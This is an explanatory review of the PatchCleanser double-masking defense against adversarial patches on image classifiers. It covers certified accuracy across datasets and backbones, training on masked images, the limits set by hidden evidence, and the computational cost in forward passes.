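*PatchCleanser* also compares certified robust accuracy with accuracy under actual attacks, using 1,000 random test images from each of three datasets, including ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet. Xiang and colleagues optimised patches against an undefended Vision Transformer, then ran the defense on the patched images with the same type of network. The weaker attack took 100 optimisation steps at one random location, and the stronger took 200 steps at ten locations.

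| Dataset | Accuracy, weaker attack | Accuracy, stronger attack | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 98.5% | 97.3% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet | 77.2% | 69.9% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 93.7% | 90.2% |

The stronger attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0% on all three datasets. With double masking, ImageNet accuracy under this attack was 6.3 points above the certified figure. Some of the images in this gap may be safe without a certificate, but the experiment can't show how many, because the patches were aimed at the undefended network. An attack that took the masks into account might fool the defense on more of these images.

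### Guarantees for individual patch locations

An image that fails certification often still has a guarantee against most patch locations. For a patch hidden by mask c, the proof only uses the pairs that contain c, so the classifier can be wrong on every other pair without affecting the result. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025), which extends patch defenses to classifiers that assign several labels to one image, proves this version of the theorem. When the classifier mislabels the image with a pair of masks applied, the certification procedure marks both masks as vulnerable. Double masking remains correct for every patch that lies inside at least one unmarked mask.

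In the 6 × 6 grid for a 32 × 32 patch, each mask hides the patch at 33 × 33 = 1,089 of its 37,249 possible positions. If the classifier misclassifies the image under exactly one pair of masks, at most 2,178 positions, or about 6%, lose their guarantee. The defense is provably right for the other 94%, but the image does not count towards certified robust accuracy, because the attacker can choose a position without a guarantee.

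This finer check does not certify any additional images against a patch that can be anywhere. Each mask in the grid hides the patch at some positions where no other mask does, so a guarantee for every position requires all 36 masks to be unmarked, which is the same condition as two-mask correctness.

### How a clean image can get a wrong label

On an unattacked image with two-mask correctness, all one-mask predictions are right, so the algorithm returns the true label through Case I. Without two-mask correctness, it can return a wrong label in any of the three cases. The simplest failure occurs in Case I, when the classifier makes the same mistake under every mask. Case III fails when the predictions vary between masks and the most frequent one is wrong.

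Case II can mislabel an image that the undefended classifier gets right. Suppose one mask hides the head of a dog, and the classifier takes the rest of the animal for a cat. The other 35 one-mask predictions are "dog". If the classifier still returns "cat" whichever second mask we add, the disagreer passes and the algorithm returns "cat", whereas a simple majority vote would have returned "dog". The algorithm cannot make an exception here, because an attacked photograph of a cat could produce the same pattern of predictions, with the patch causing the 35 "dog" predictions.

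Requiring all the two-mask predictions to agree makes such errors less likely. Xiang and colleagues also tested challenger masking, a faster second round with the same certificate but a weaker condition for trusting a disagreer, and its clean accuracy was lower. Adding masks makes the condition stricter, because a wrong disagreer's label then has to hold under more second masks. They suggest this explains the otherwise odd result that a larger mask set, designed for many rectangular patch shapes, had higher clean accuracy than the standard set on 500 ImageNet images (85.4% versus 84.2%). The difference is six images, so it is weak evidence for the explanation.

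## How accurate is it with large pretrained classifiers?

Double masking can be used with any classifier, but its guarantee covers only images with two-mask correctness, and the number of such images depends on the classifier. Suppose a program labels every picture "hamster". Masks never change its output, so double masking with this program is provably robust on every photograph of a hamster. ImageNet's validation set has the same number of images in each of its 1,000 classes, so the program's clean accuracy and certified robust accuracy are both 0.1%. A useful defense needs a classifier that is accurate both on whole images and on images partly hidden by two masks.

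### What "any classifier" means in practice

Double masking uses only the backbone's labels, so a defender can switch to a better backbone that takes the same image size and keep the masks, the decision rule and the proof. Certificates from the old backbone do not apply to the new one, which may label some masked images differently, so the defender has to rerun the certification procedure on the test set.

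Defenses that rely on small receptive fields can't use an off-the-shelf backbone in this way. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues measured how much this restriction lowers accuracy before any defense is applied. BagNet-17, a version of ResNet-50 in which each final feature depends on only 17 × 17 pixels, labelled 67.3% of ImageNet images correctly, about 13 points below the 80.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

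Xiang and colleagues chose three types of backbone for *PatchCleanser*, all with publicly available weights. ResNetV2-50 is a convolutional network, which builds features by combining neighbouring pixels layer by layer. ViT-B/16 is a Vision Transformer (ViT) that splits the image into 196 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and relates them through attention, which sets how strongly each block influences every other based on the image's content. ResMLP-S24 also splits the image into blocks, but mixes them with weights that are the same for every image.

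Every network took 224 × 224 pixel images and used the default 6 × 6 grid of masks. By default, Xiang and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on images with two randomly placed squares blanked out, an optional step that makes the networks less sensitive to masks.

### The 2022 results

The next table gives the ImageNet results from *PatchCleanser*. The clean accuracy with the defense is for masks designed against a 2% patch, and it hardly changes for the other two patch sizes.

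| Backbone | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.8% | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| ResMLP-S24 | 80.2% | 79.4% | 58.4% | 53.8% | 50.7% |

Double masking lowered each backbone's clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The best earlier defense, a *PatchGuard* variant, had 54.6% clean accuracy and certified 26.0% of the images against a 2% patch. Xiang and Mittal point out that the ViT's certified robust accuracy was higher than the clean accuracy of every earlier certified defense, which means it was guaranteed to label more images correctly under attack than those defenses labeled correctly with no attack.

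The defense reduces clean accuracy only slightly because it can label an unattacked image correctly without certifying it. If the backbone mislabels a dog under one pair of masks, the image can't be certified, but the defense will usually still return "dog". This is why the ViT can have 83.9% clean accuracy but certify only 62.1% of the images.

Accuracy was much higher on easier datasets. On ImageNette, the ViT had 99.6% clean accuracy and certified 96.4% of the images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels, compared with 95.0% and 86.7% for the best earlier defense. On CIFAR-10, it had 98.7% clean accuracy and certified 89.1% against a 2.4% patch. BagCert, the best earlier defense on CIFAR-10, takes a vote among features with small receptive fields. It had 86.0% clean accuracy and certified 60.0%.

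In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the defenses differ in their backbones as well as their algorithms. Xiang and colleagues enlarged the 32 × 32 images to 224 × 224 so that they could use networks pretrained on ImageNet, whereas BagCert worked at the original resolution. Some of the improvement must come from the stronger backbone. But being able to use such a backbone is the main practical advantage of double masking, so subtracting this part would make little sense.

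### Larger patches

Xiang and colleagues also tested the ViT on ImageNet against much larger patches, still with 36 masks. In the table below, the mask widths and the share of the image hidden by two masks follow from the formulas for a 6 × 6 grid.

| Patch | Share of the image | Mask width | Hidden by two masks, at most | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 2% | 64 | 16% | 62.1% |
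| 39 × 39 | 3% | 69 | 19% | 59.0% |
| 64 × 64 | 8% | 90 | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 × 112 | 25% | 130 | 65% | 20.5% |

In the last row, the attacker controls a quarter of the image. Two masks in opposite corners leave only two squares of 94 × 94 pixels visible. The backbone must label the image correctly from these squares and under the other 665 mask combinations, which it does for about one image in five. Band voting certifies nothing at this size, or even against a patch 96 pixels wide. The 96-pixel patch touches 114 of the 224 bands, so the leading label would need a margin of more than 228 votes, but there are only 224 votes in total.

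Clean accuracy falls much more slowly. It is still above 80% with the masks for a 112 × 112 patch, even though all 36 masks cover the central 36 × 36 pixels, so the backbone never receives them. With the masks for a 192 × 192 patch, clean accuracy drops to 0.1%, the same as guessing. Each of these masks is 197 pixels wide and leaves only parts of a 27-pixel border visible.

### Why backbones with similar clean accuracy certify different numbers of images

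On ImageNet with a 2% patch, the defended ViT is 2.3 points ahead of the ResNet in clean accuracy but 9.1 points ahead in certified robust accuracy. All certified images are also labelled correctly when clean, and they make up 74% of the correctly labelled clean images for the ViT, 68% for the ResMLP and 65% for the ResNet. If the ViT had the ResNet's clean accuracy but kept its own 74% share, it would certify 60.4% of all images. Better clean accuracy therefore accounts for about 1.7 of the 9.1 points, and the other 7.4 come from the ViT keeping the right label under masks more often.

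Without the extra training on masked images, the backbones differ even more. The ResNet had 81.1% clean accuracy and certified 41.6% of the images, while the ViT had 83.6% and certified 59.4%. The ResMLP had the lowest clean accuracy, at 79.6%, but certified 53.1%, 11.5 points more than the ResNet. Choosing between the ResNet and the ResMLP by ImageNet accuracy would therefore have given the weaker guarantee.

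Clean accuracy is a poor guide to certified robust accuracy because an image is certified only if the classifier labels all 666 masked copies correctly. Certified robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the classifier's accuracy under any one pair of masks. If two masks over the middle of the picture reduce accuracy to 55%, the defense can certify at most 55% of the images.

Small error rates also add up over the 666 masked copies of each image. If errors were independent, an error rate of 0.1% per copy would leave only 51% of images without an error. Real errors are far from independent, since they concentrate on difficult images and on masks that hide the object, so the effect is weaker. Still, two backbones with only slightly different average accuracy on masked images can differ greatly in certified robust accuracy.

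Xiang and colleagues attribute the ViT's lead to earlier findings that ViTs handle hidden pixels better. The way each architecture processes the mask may explain this. A mask adds long, straight edges that were not in the photograph, and Saha and colleagues suggest that these edges affect predictions, as does the loss of the hidden content. In a ViT, many of the hidden blocks are completely uniform, and attention may give them little weight. A convolutional network processes the mask's edges with the same filters it uses for real ones. However, the *PatchCleanser* experiments don't isolate the effect of architecture, because ViT-B/16 also has roughly three times as many parameters as either of the other backbones.

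Saha and colleagues provide another comparison, with a ConvNeXt-tiny in place of the ResMLP. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with several design changes borrowed from Vision Transformers, and the tiny version is about as large as ResNet-50. These are their results on ImageNet against a 2% patch, with the same kind of training on randomly masked images as in *PatchCleanser*:

| Backbone | Clean, defended | Certified | Certified share of correct images |
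|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | 81.2% | 54.3% | 67% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 82.2% | 58.3% | 71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.2% | 61.2% | 74% |

ConvNeXt closes more than half of the gap between the ResNet and the ViT, so convolutions cannot fully explain the ResNet's low score. On ImageNette, ConvNeXt even certified slightly more images than the ViT, 97.3% against 97.0%.

The two papers' certified figures for the same two backbones differ by about a point, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs. The ResNet gets 53.0% in one paper and 54.3% in the other, and the ViT gets 62.1% and 61.2%. The ResMLP's 0.8-point lead over the ResNet after masked training is therefore too small to mean much, but the ViT's lead of seven to nine points appears in both papers.

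### Why the gap depends on the dataset

With a ViT and a 2% patch, the gap between clean and certified accuracy is 21.8 points on ImageNet and 3.2 points on ImageNette. Both experiments used photographs from the same source, the same image size and the same masks, so the main difference is the classes. ImageNette's ten classes are easy to tell apart, so almost any visible part of the object is enough to rule out the other nine. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and two similar breeds may differ mainly in markings that a mask can hide.

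ImageNet images that the backbone misclassifies without a mask almost never receive a certificate, although they could in principle, because two-mask correctness does not involve the unmasked image. In their 2025 work on detection, Zhou and colleagues examined 8,751 ImageNet images that their classifier mislabelled and found only one that got the right label under every mask applied on its own. The accuracy of the undefended backbone is therefore, in practice, a ceiling for certified robust accuracy.

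Results also vary widely within ImageNet. Xiang and colleagues used the dataset's bounding boxes to measure how much of each image the labelled objects fill, and found that the ViT generally certified a higher share of images with larger objects. Some objects are so small that a 32 × 32 patch can cover them completely. No recovery defense can work on such an image unless the background reveals the label.

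Object size does not explain all of the variation. The ViT certified every validation image of some classes, including hamsters, rapeseed and African hunting dogs, but only two of the 50 images (4%) in each of the classes "screen" and "Appenzeller", a Swiss dog breed. Xiang and colleagues left the reasons to future work. Class overlap is a likely reason, since ImageNet also has a class for computer monitors and classes for other Swiss mountain dogs with similar coats. The ViT probably mislabels many of these images even without masks.

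It would be natural to conclude that the gap grows with the number of classes. Results for the same ViT on six datasets show that this is only partly true:

| Dataset | Classes | Patch | Clean, defended | Certified | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 10 | 2% | 99.6% | 96.4% | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% | 9.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 2.4% | 97.8% | 71.7% | 26.1 |
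| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2.4% | 92.7% | 69.2% | 23.5 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 2% | 99.6% | 98.0% | 1.6 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 21.8 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain small pictures of everyday objects and animals, but the gap is more than twice as wide on CIFAR-100, which has finer classes. SVHN has the widest gap in the table despite having only ten classes, and Flowers-102 has the narrowest.

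Accuracy depends more on whether the evidence for a class is spread over the image or concentrated in one place. An SVHN image is centred on a single digit, and hiding the left half of an 8 can leave something that looks like a 3. A photograph of a flower usually shows many petals with the same shape and colour, so some remain visible under any two masks. This explanation fits the table, but the experiments did not test it directly.

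Traffic signs are a more extreme case. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on 43 classes of German traffic signs, without showing it any masked images. The defended network had 96.1% clean accuracy on 2,000 test images but certified only 4.8% of them. Many of these signs differ only in a small symbol or number at the centre, which a single mask can hide. High clean accuracy on a new task is therefore a poor predictor of how many images the defense will certify.

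### Results with newer backbones

Double-masking works with any image classifier, so its certified robust accuracy should rise as classifiers improve. Few published results test this. Most later papers use backbones of the same types and sizes as the original work. Lyu and colleagues used ResNetV2-50 and ViT-B/16 again in 2025, and Saxena and colleagues used a ResNet-50 in 2026.

The best evidence on newer pretraining concerns masked autoencoding (MAE), in which a network learns from unlabelled images by reconstructing hidden blocks. This seems like good preparation for a defense that also hides parts of the image. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B with MAE weights on randomly masked images, then applied double masking to the image blocks before the first attention layer. The defended network had 82.5% clean accuracy, compared with 83.7% without the defense, and certified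 61.6% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch.

That is no improvement on the 62.1% from 2022, but the comparison is unfair because the original PatchCleanser models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of labelled images, while PATCHCURE used only the 1.3 million training images of the standard dataset. When Xiang and colleagues reran PatchCleanser without the additional data, it had 82.5% clean accuracy and certified 61.1%. MAE may therefore make up for some missing labelled data, but the results do not show that it makes a ViT much more stable under masks than ordinary pretraining followed by training on masked images.

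*PATCHCURE* also tests one larger network. Its method masks features at the end of the network instead of pixels, which lowers all the scores, so only the difference between networks is informative here. Replacing ViT-Base with ViT-Large raised clean accuracy from 78.3% to 80.3% and certified robust accuracy from 44.2% to 47.7%. The larger backbone thus helped certification slightly more than clean accuracy. *MRCert*, published by Zhou and colleagues in 2026, used another of the *PATCHCURE* networks, again with MAE weights, so recent work has stayed close to this design.

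Few published results cover double masking of pixels with ViTs larger than ViT-Base, or with CLIP-style models, which learn by matching images to captions. A rough calculation can isolate the effect of better clean accuracy. If a backbone had 90% clean accuracy with the defense and certified 74% of its correctly labelled images, as ViT-B/16 did, its certified robust accuracy would be about 67%, less than five points above the 2022 result. A much larger improvement would require fewer errors on masked images, which a model's ordinary ImageNet score does not measure.

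### Is PatchCleanser still the state of the art?

In 2023, Saha and colleagues certified 63.1% of ImageNet images, compared with 62.1% in the original PatchCleanser results. They used the same decision rule and the same type of ViT, but chose harder masks during training. The gain came with a small loss in clean accuracy, to 82.0%. In 2025, Jacob and colleagues described PatchCleanser as the current state of the art among certified defenses that return a single label, which was fair for the decision rule but not for the original certified figure. The double-masking version in *PATCHCURE* was half a point ahead of the PatchCleanser rerun, which is within the variation between training runs.

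Late in 2025, Lyu and colleagues challenged PatchCleanser's decision rule. They also treat PatchCleanser as the state of the art, but claim that *CertMask* certifies more images with a single round of masks.

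## Why must the classifier recognise masked images, and how is it trained to?

With the default 36 masks, an image loses its certificate if the classifier mislabels even one of its 666 two-masked copies. Ordinary training images contain no blanked-out rectangles, so defenders usually fine-tune the classifier on masked images first. The published training methods differ mainly in how they choose the masks.

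### The worst mask pair decides

The margin of a masked copy is the network's score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label. The network classifies the copy correctly when the margin is positive. An image gets a certificate exactly when the smallest of its 666 margins is positive, so certified robust accuracy measures the network's accuracy on the worst mask pair for each image.

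Accuracy averaged over all the masked copies can be misleading. Suppose one network mislabels 5 of the 666 copies of every test image. It is right on more than 99% of the copies, but none of the images can be certified, because certification requires every copy of an image to be labelled correctly. Suppose another network mislabels every copy of 10% of the images and labels all the other copies correctly. It is right on 90% of the copies, and 90% of the images can be certified.

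Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss ℓ, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true label. To train directly for certificates, a defender would minimise

E[ max ℓ(F(x ⊙ b₀ ⊙ b₁), y) ]

where F stands for the network's probabilities, the average E runs over the training images x with their labels y, and the maximum runs over all pairs of masks b₀ and b₁ in the covering set. If the maximum for an image is below log 2, or about 0.69, the network gives the true label a probability above one half under every pair, which is enough for a certificate. But finding the maximum takes 666 forward passes for each image, every time the image comes up in training. The cheapest alternative is to pick masks at random, which lowers the average loss over masks instead of the maximum.

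### Why training leaves the guarantee intact

The proof behind double masking does not depend on how the network was trained. Training affects which images have two-mask correctness, and the certification procedure checks that condition on the finished network. If a training method works badly, fewer images get certificates, but every certificate is still valid.

Training for double masking does not need any adversarial patches. The network only has to classify 666 clean, partly masked versions of each image correctly, and the defender can test all of them. In adversarial training, the defender usually trains on attacked images and hopes that the network will also resist attacks it has not met.

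The masks used in training can differ in size, position or shape from those used by the defense. But the defender has to keep the test images out of the training set, or the certified percentage would be a poor estimate of how many new images can be certified.

### Cutout

Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned their backbones with Cutout, which DeVries and Taylor had proposed in 2017 to reduce overfitting. Cutout blanks out squares at random positions in each training image and leaves the label unchanged. *PatchCleanser* used two squares of 128 × 128 pixels on each 224 × 224 image. The squares always overlap, but together they can hide up to 63% of the image, about four times as much as two of the default masks against a 2% patch. For datasets other than ImageNet, the researchers started from ImageNet weights and trained for ten passes through the data. Cutout works with any architecture and adds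 little computation to training.

Xiang and colleagues also trained every backbone without Cutout. The next table gives certified robust accuracy without and with it, for a 2% patch on ImageNet, ImageNette and Flowers-102 and a 2.4% patch on the other datasets.

| Dataset | ResNetV2-50 | ViT-B/16 | ResMLP-S24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 88.1% → 94.4% | 94.2% → 96.4% | 91.3% → 95.3% |
| ImageNet | 41.6% → 53.0% | 59.4% → 62.1% | 53.1% → 53.8% |
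| CIFAR-10 | 39.4% → 78.8% | 77.5% → 89.1% | 62.0% → 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.8% → 53.6% | 54.2% → 69.2% | 32.6% → 50.6% |
| SVHN | 0.9% → 65.3% | 18.4% → 71.7% | 8.8% → 57.0% |
| Flowers-102 | 61.0% → 84.8% | 96.3% → 98.0% | 60.3% → 79.2% |

The largest gains are on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Without Cutout, the defended ResNet labelled 96.6% of the clean images correctly but certified fewer than one in a hundred. With Cutout, it labelled 96.9% correctly and certified about two in three. So most of these images still contain enough evidence to identify the digit under two masks, but the network trained without Cutout had not learned to use it.

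Without Cutout, the ResNet certified fewer images than the ResMLP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but with Cutout it certified more. Some of the ResNet's weakness under masks therefore comes from its training, not its architecture.

The gains on ImageNet were much smaller for two of the backbones, at 2.7 points for the ViT and 0.7 for the ResMLP. The ResMLP's gain is within the variation expected between training runs. Xiang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains partly to the difficulty of training on ImageNet.

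Training on masked images raised the defended clean accuracy in 16 of the 18 comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it by 0.2 points in the other. Accuracy probably rose because double masking runs the backbone only on masked copies, even when there is no attack. A network that makes fewer mistakes on those copies produces fewer wrong disagreers, so the defense makes fewer mistakes too.

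Cutout is still a standard choice. Lyu and colleagues used PatchCleanser's version of it for all three of their backbones in 2025.

### Greedy Cutout

Two random squares will rarely hide exactly what matters most in a given photograph. Saha and colleagues therefore proposed Greedy Cutout, which looks for a mask pair with a high loss and trains the network on that pair. For each training image, with a 3 × 3 grid of masks, the method works as follows:

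1. Apply each of the nine masks on its own and compute the loss.
2. Keep the mask with the highest loss.
3. Add each of the other eight masks to it in turn, and keep the pair with the highest loss.
4. Update the network's weights on the image with this pair applied.

The greedy search takes 9 + 8 = 17 forward passes, compared with 45 for trying every pair. With a 6 × 6 grid, it takes 36 + 35 = 71 instead of 666. It needs 2N − 1 passes for N masks, while the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of N, so it avoids more passes on finer grids.

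Greedy Cutout still takes much more computation than random Cutout, which needs no search. Computing a weight update takes roughly twice as much work as a forward pass, so an ordinary training step is equivalent to about three forward passes. A greedy step is equivalent to about 20 with nine masks and 74 with 36, or roughly 7 and 25 times as much work as an ordinary step. A full search over 36 masks would take more than 200 times as much. This extra work is needed only during training and doesn't slow classification afterwards.

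The greedy search can miss the worst pair of masks. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs of the same breed. Hiding one dog barely raises the loss because the other is still visible, but hiding both raises it a lot. If a mask over a telltale part of the background gives the highest loss on its own, the search keeps that mask and never tests the pair that hides both dogs. The network then trains on an easier pair than the worst one. This can lower certified robust accuracy, but it can't produce a false certificate, because certification still checks every pair.

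Saha and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a ViT-B/16 and a patch covering 3% of the pixels. With a 3 × 3 grid, switching from random Cutout to Greedy Cutout raised certified robust accuracy from 52.5% to 57.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.4% to 81.1%. On a validation set of 50,000 images, that is about 2,600 more images certified and 650 fewer unattacked images classified correctly. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the defender expects attacks.

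With a 6 × 6 grid, certified robust accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.3%. The greedy result with nine masks is 0.4 points below the random result with 36, so better training can make up for most of the loss from using fewer, larger masks. Against a 2% patch, the gain was smaller, at 1.9 points.

Saha and colleagues also describe a multi-size variant that takes 26 forward passes per image. This number is consistent with a coarse-to-fine search, in which the program tries nine large masks, then the four small masks inside the worst of them, and repeats both steps for the second mask: 2 × (9 + 4) = 26. For a 39-pixel patch, which covers 3% of the image, each 100-pixel mask in the 3 × 3 grid contains exactly four of the 69-pixel masks in the 6 × 6 grid. But for a 32-pixel patch, the small mask over columns 33 to 96 extends one pixel beyond the large mask over columns 0 to 95, and no other large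 mask contains it.

Jacob and colleagues used both kinds of Cutout for classifiers that assign several labels to an image. Their random version blanked out two squares, each covering a quarter of the image, and their greedy version used 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 grids. They left out the multi-size variant because they had difficulty dividing the masks into smaller ones.

### Mask-aware training on traffic signs

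The ResNet-50 that certified only 4.8% of German traffic signs had never trained on masked images. Saxena and colleagues also trained a version of it on masked signs from the same dataset, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). In their threat model, the attacker places a square patch covering 2.4% of the image. They repeated the comparison with a small five-layer convolutional network, trained from scratch on 32 × 32 images instead of the ResNet-50's 128 × 128.

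With normal training, the small network had an error rate of about 3% when tested under each mask at the border of the image, but 50–59% under each of the four masks over the centre, out of 36 masks tested one at a time. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike when the digits are hidden, and the network certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

Of the 666 mask pairs, 138 include at least one of these four masks. Even under the worst single mask, the network classified about 41% of the images correctly, but only 1.7% were certified. Other masks and pairs must have caused errors on nearly all of that 41%.

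Saxena and colleagues call their method mask-aware training. It trains the network on images covered by pairs of masks from the defense's own set. For each training image, the program picks the first mask uniformly from all 36. It picks the second from the 4 × 4 block in the middle of the mask grid with probability ½, and otherwise from all 36, so each mask in the middle block is 3.25 times as likely to be the second pick as each mask around the edge. The program then applies both masks and updates the weights as usual. Because it doesn't have to search for masks, a training step takes about as much computation as an ordinary one.

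These are the results on 2,000 test images. The last two columns give accuracy on images with an actual adversarial patch.

| Network and training | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified | Patched, undefended | Patched, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
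| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With normal training, double masking made both networks slightly less accurate on images patched by this attack than no defense, because the networks misclassified so many masked signs. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covered fewer than 5% of the images. With mask-aware training, double masking helped both networks, and the ResNet-50 certified 60.0% of the signs, but defended clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

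The small network gained almost as much as the ResNet-50, which has about 32 times as many parameters. On this task, training on masked signs mattered far more than the network's size or pretraining.

Saxena and colleagues call the normally trained version in this comparison "PatchCleanser", but PatchCleanser uses Cutout by default, and they did not test ordinary Cutout. Their experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using the defense's own masks and favouring the centre from the benefit of training on any masked images. The SVHN results suggest that training on any masked images may explain much of the gain. Random squares alone raised the ResNet's certified robust accuracy by 64 points on SVHN, whose pictures are also small with a decisive symbol in the middle.

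Saxena and colleagues trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs. The 55-point gain is too large to be due to chance, but the 6.5-point difference between the two mask-aware networks is less certain. They used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images because each image takes 666 forward passes.

The accuracy on patched images deserves less weight than the certified figures. All the patches were digital, and the attack ran for 100 optimisation steps at one random location against the undefended network. It left the undefended networks with 70–81% accuracy, so it was fairly weak. An attacker who took the masks into account could probably do more damage, though only on images without a certificate.

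The loss of clean accuracy may be avoidable. Every training image had two masks on it, so the networks never trained on a whole sign. The method can leave a share of the images unmasked, but that share was zero for the published models. With Cutout on SVHN, defended clean accuracy rose slightly.

### When the masks hide the evidence

Training can only teach a network to use evidence that is still visible. The covering property ensures that every possible patch is hidden by at least one mask, but it also means that the masks can hide small objects. With the default masks for a 32 × 32 patch, at least one mask completely hides any object that fits inside a 32 × 32 square, wherever it is in the picture. Two neighbouring masks together can completely hide any object that fits inside a 65 × 32 rectangle. When the object is hidden, the network can get the right label only from the background.

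When the masks hide the whole object, the background is sometimes enough to classify the image, since a snowy slope makes a ski more likely than a surfboard. But training on such images also encourages the network to rely on backgrounds, which may be different when it is deployed. Greedy Cutout may make this worse, because the mask pair with the highest loss often hides the whole object. Some training images then contain too little information to classify well, which could explain some of the lost clean accuracy. The published experiments do not test this.

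Speed-limit signs are harder still, because the background rarely reveals the number. Mask-aware training greatly reduced the small network's errors under the central masks, so some parts of the digits must have remained visible. It is less clear how many of these signs the network can certify, because Saxena and colleagues don't break down the certified images by class. Speed limits make up about a third of the test images, so a network could reach 60.0% without certifying any of them.

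For some pairs of images, no recovery defense can guarantee the right label for both, even if it uses no masks. The following argument does not come from the published papers. Two images with different true labels may differ only inside two separate regions, P and Q, each small enough for one patch to cover. The attacker can patch P in the first image to match the second, or patch Q in the second image to match the first. Both attacks produce the same picture, so a defense that always gives the same answer to the same picture must be wrong about at least one of the two originals.

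A 3 and an 8 come close to this situation. The 8 has two strokes on its left side that the 3 lacks. If a patch can cover either stroke, the attacker can remove the upper one from the 8 or add the lower one to the 3, and get the same figure. The attacker can therefore make a 30 sign and an 80 sign indistinguishable with only one patch on each.

Under any defense, an image has to remain recognisable with two patch-sized regions hidden. Double masking requires more because its masks are larger than the patch. If two images with different labels become identical under the same pair of masks, the network has to give both masked versions the same label, so at most one image can be certified. Better training won't help, but smaller masks might, by leaving the distinguishing detail visible.

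The mask itself can also look like evidence for a class. Xiang and colleagues mention classifiers that recognise masks, where a blanked-out rectangle could change the picture's meaning. They suggest colouring the defence's masks and training the classifier to tell them apart from real ones. The proof holds for any fixed colour, because the mask still replaces the patch's pixels.

If the masks hide too much, the defender can use a finer grid with smaller masks. Going from a 6 × 6 to a 12 × 12 grid raises the number of mask pairs from 666 to 10,440.

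## How many forward passes does it need, and how can they be cut?

An undefended classifier needs one forward pass per image. Double masking with the default 36 masks needs at least 36, because the first round classifies the image once under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, the algorithm stops after this round. A certified clean image always takes exactly 36 passes, because certification requires the classifier to be correct under every pair of masks, which implies that it is also correct under each single mask.

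### Counting the passes

Each disagreer adds at most 35 passes, one for every second mask except its own, because the program already has that label. With d disagreers, the total is at most 36 + 35d.

If masks A and B both belong to disagreers, the second round needs the image under A and B twice. A program that stores each label saves one pass for every such pair, which lowers the maximum to

36 + 35d − d(d − 1)/2.

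At least one mask has the majority label, so there can be at most 35 disagreers, and only if all 36 labels are different. The formula then gives 666 predictions, the same number needed for certification. Saxena and colleagues also give 666 as the maximum for inference. That figure assumes the program stores its results, and without storage the maximum is 1,261. A program that follows the published pseudocode literally also repeats each disagreer's own mask, for a total of 1,296.

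| Masks | All labels agree | One disagreer, at most | Any number of disagreers, stored labels | Published pseudocode, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| 9 | 9 | 17 | 45 | 81 |
| 16 | 16 | 31 | 136 | 256 |
| 25 | 25 | 49 | 325 | 625 |
| 36 | 36 | 71 | 666 | 1,296 |
| 144 | 144 | 287 | 10,440 | 20,736 |

Lyu and colleagues describe PatchCleanser's computation as growing with the square of the number of masks. That holds for certification and for the worst case at inference, but a clean image needs only one pass per mask if the labels agree.

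A wrong disagreer often needs far fewer than 35 extra passes. The PatchCleanser code (Princeton INSPIRE Research Group, 2021) discards a disagreer as soon as adding a second mask changes its label, which can happen on the first extra pass.

### An attacker can slow the defense down

A certificate guarantees the label but not how long the defense takes to compute it. In its notes on the code, the Princeton INSPIRE Research Group says that a patch usually produces the same wrong label under all the masks that fail to hide it. In that case, the only masks whose labels differ from the majority on a certified image are those that hide the patch. The first of these meets the second-round test, so the defense returns the right label after 71 forward passes, about twice as many as for a clean image.

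An attacker who wants to cause a delay would look for a patch that produces many disagreers instead. Stopping at the first mismatch offers limited protection, because the attacker knows the order of the masks. The published code tries them row by row from the top left. The proof guarantees a mismatch for every wrong disagreer, but if only the last mask hides the patch, that mismatch may not come until the last pass.

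In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues measured 16.7 milliseconds for one pass of an undefended ViT-B/16. At that speed, 36 passes take 0.6 seconds, 71 take 1.2 seconds and 666 take 11 seconds. An 11-second delay may make even a correct label useless to a moving car. They timed the defense only on clean images, so it is unclear how close an actual patch can push it to the maximum number of passes.

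### Certification costs more, but only before deployment

Certification takes up to 666 passes per image, but it is run only on a labelled test set. The program can stop at the first wrong prediction, but every certified image needs all 666 passes. The ViT certifies 62.1% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, so stopping early can save at most 38% of the passes. It can save more with a weak classifier, up to 95% for the normally trained ResNet-50 that certified only 4.8% of traffic signs.

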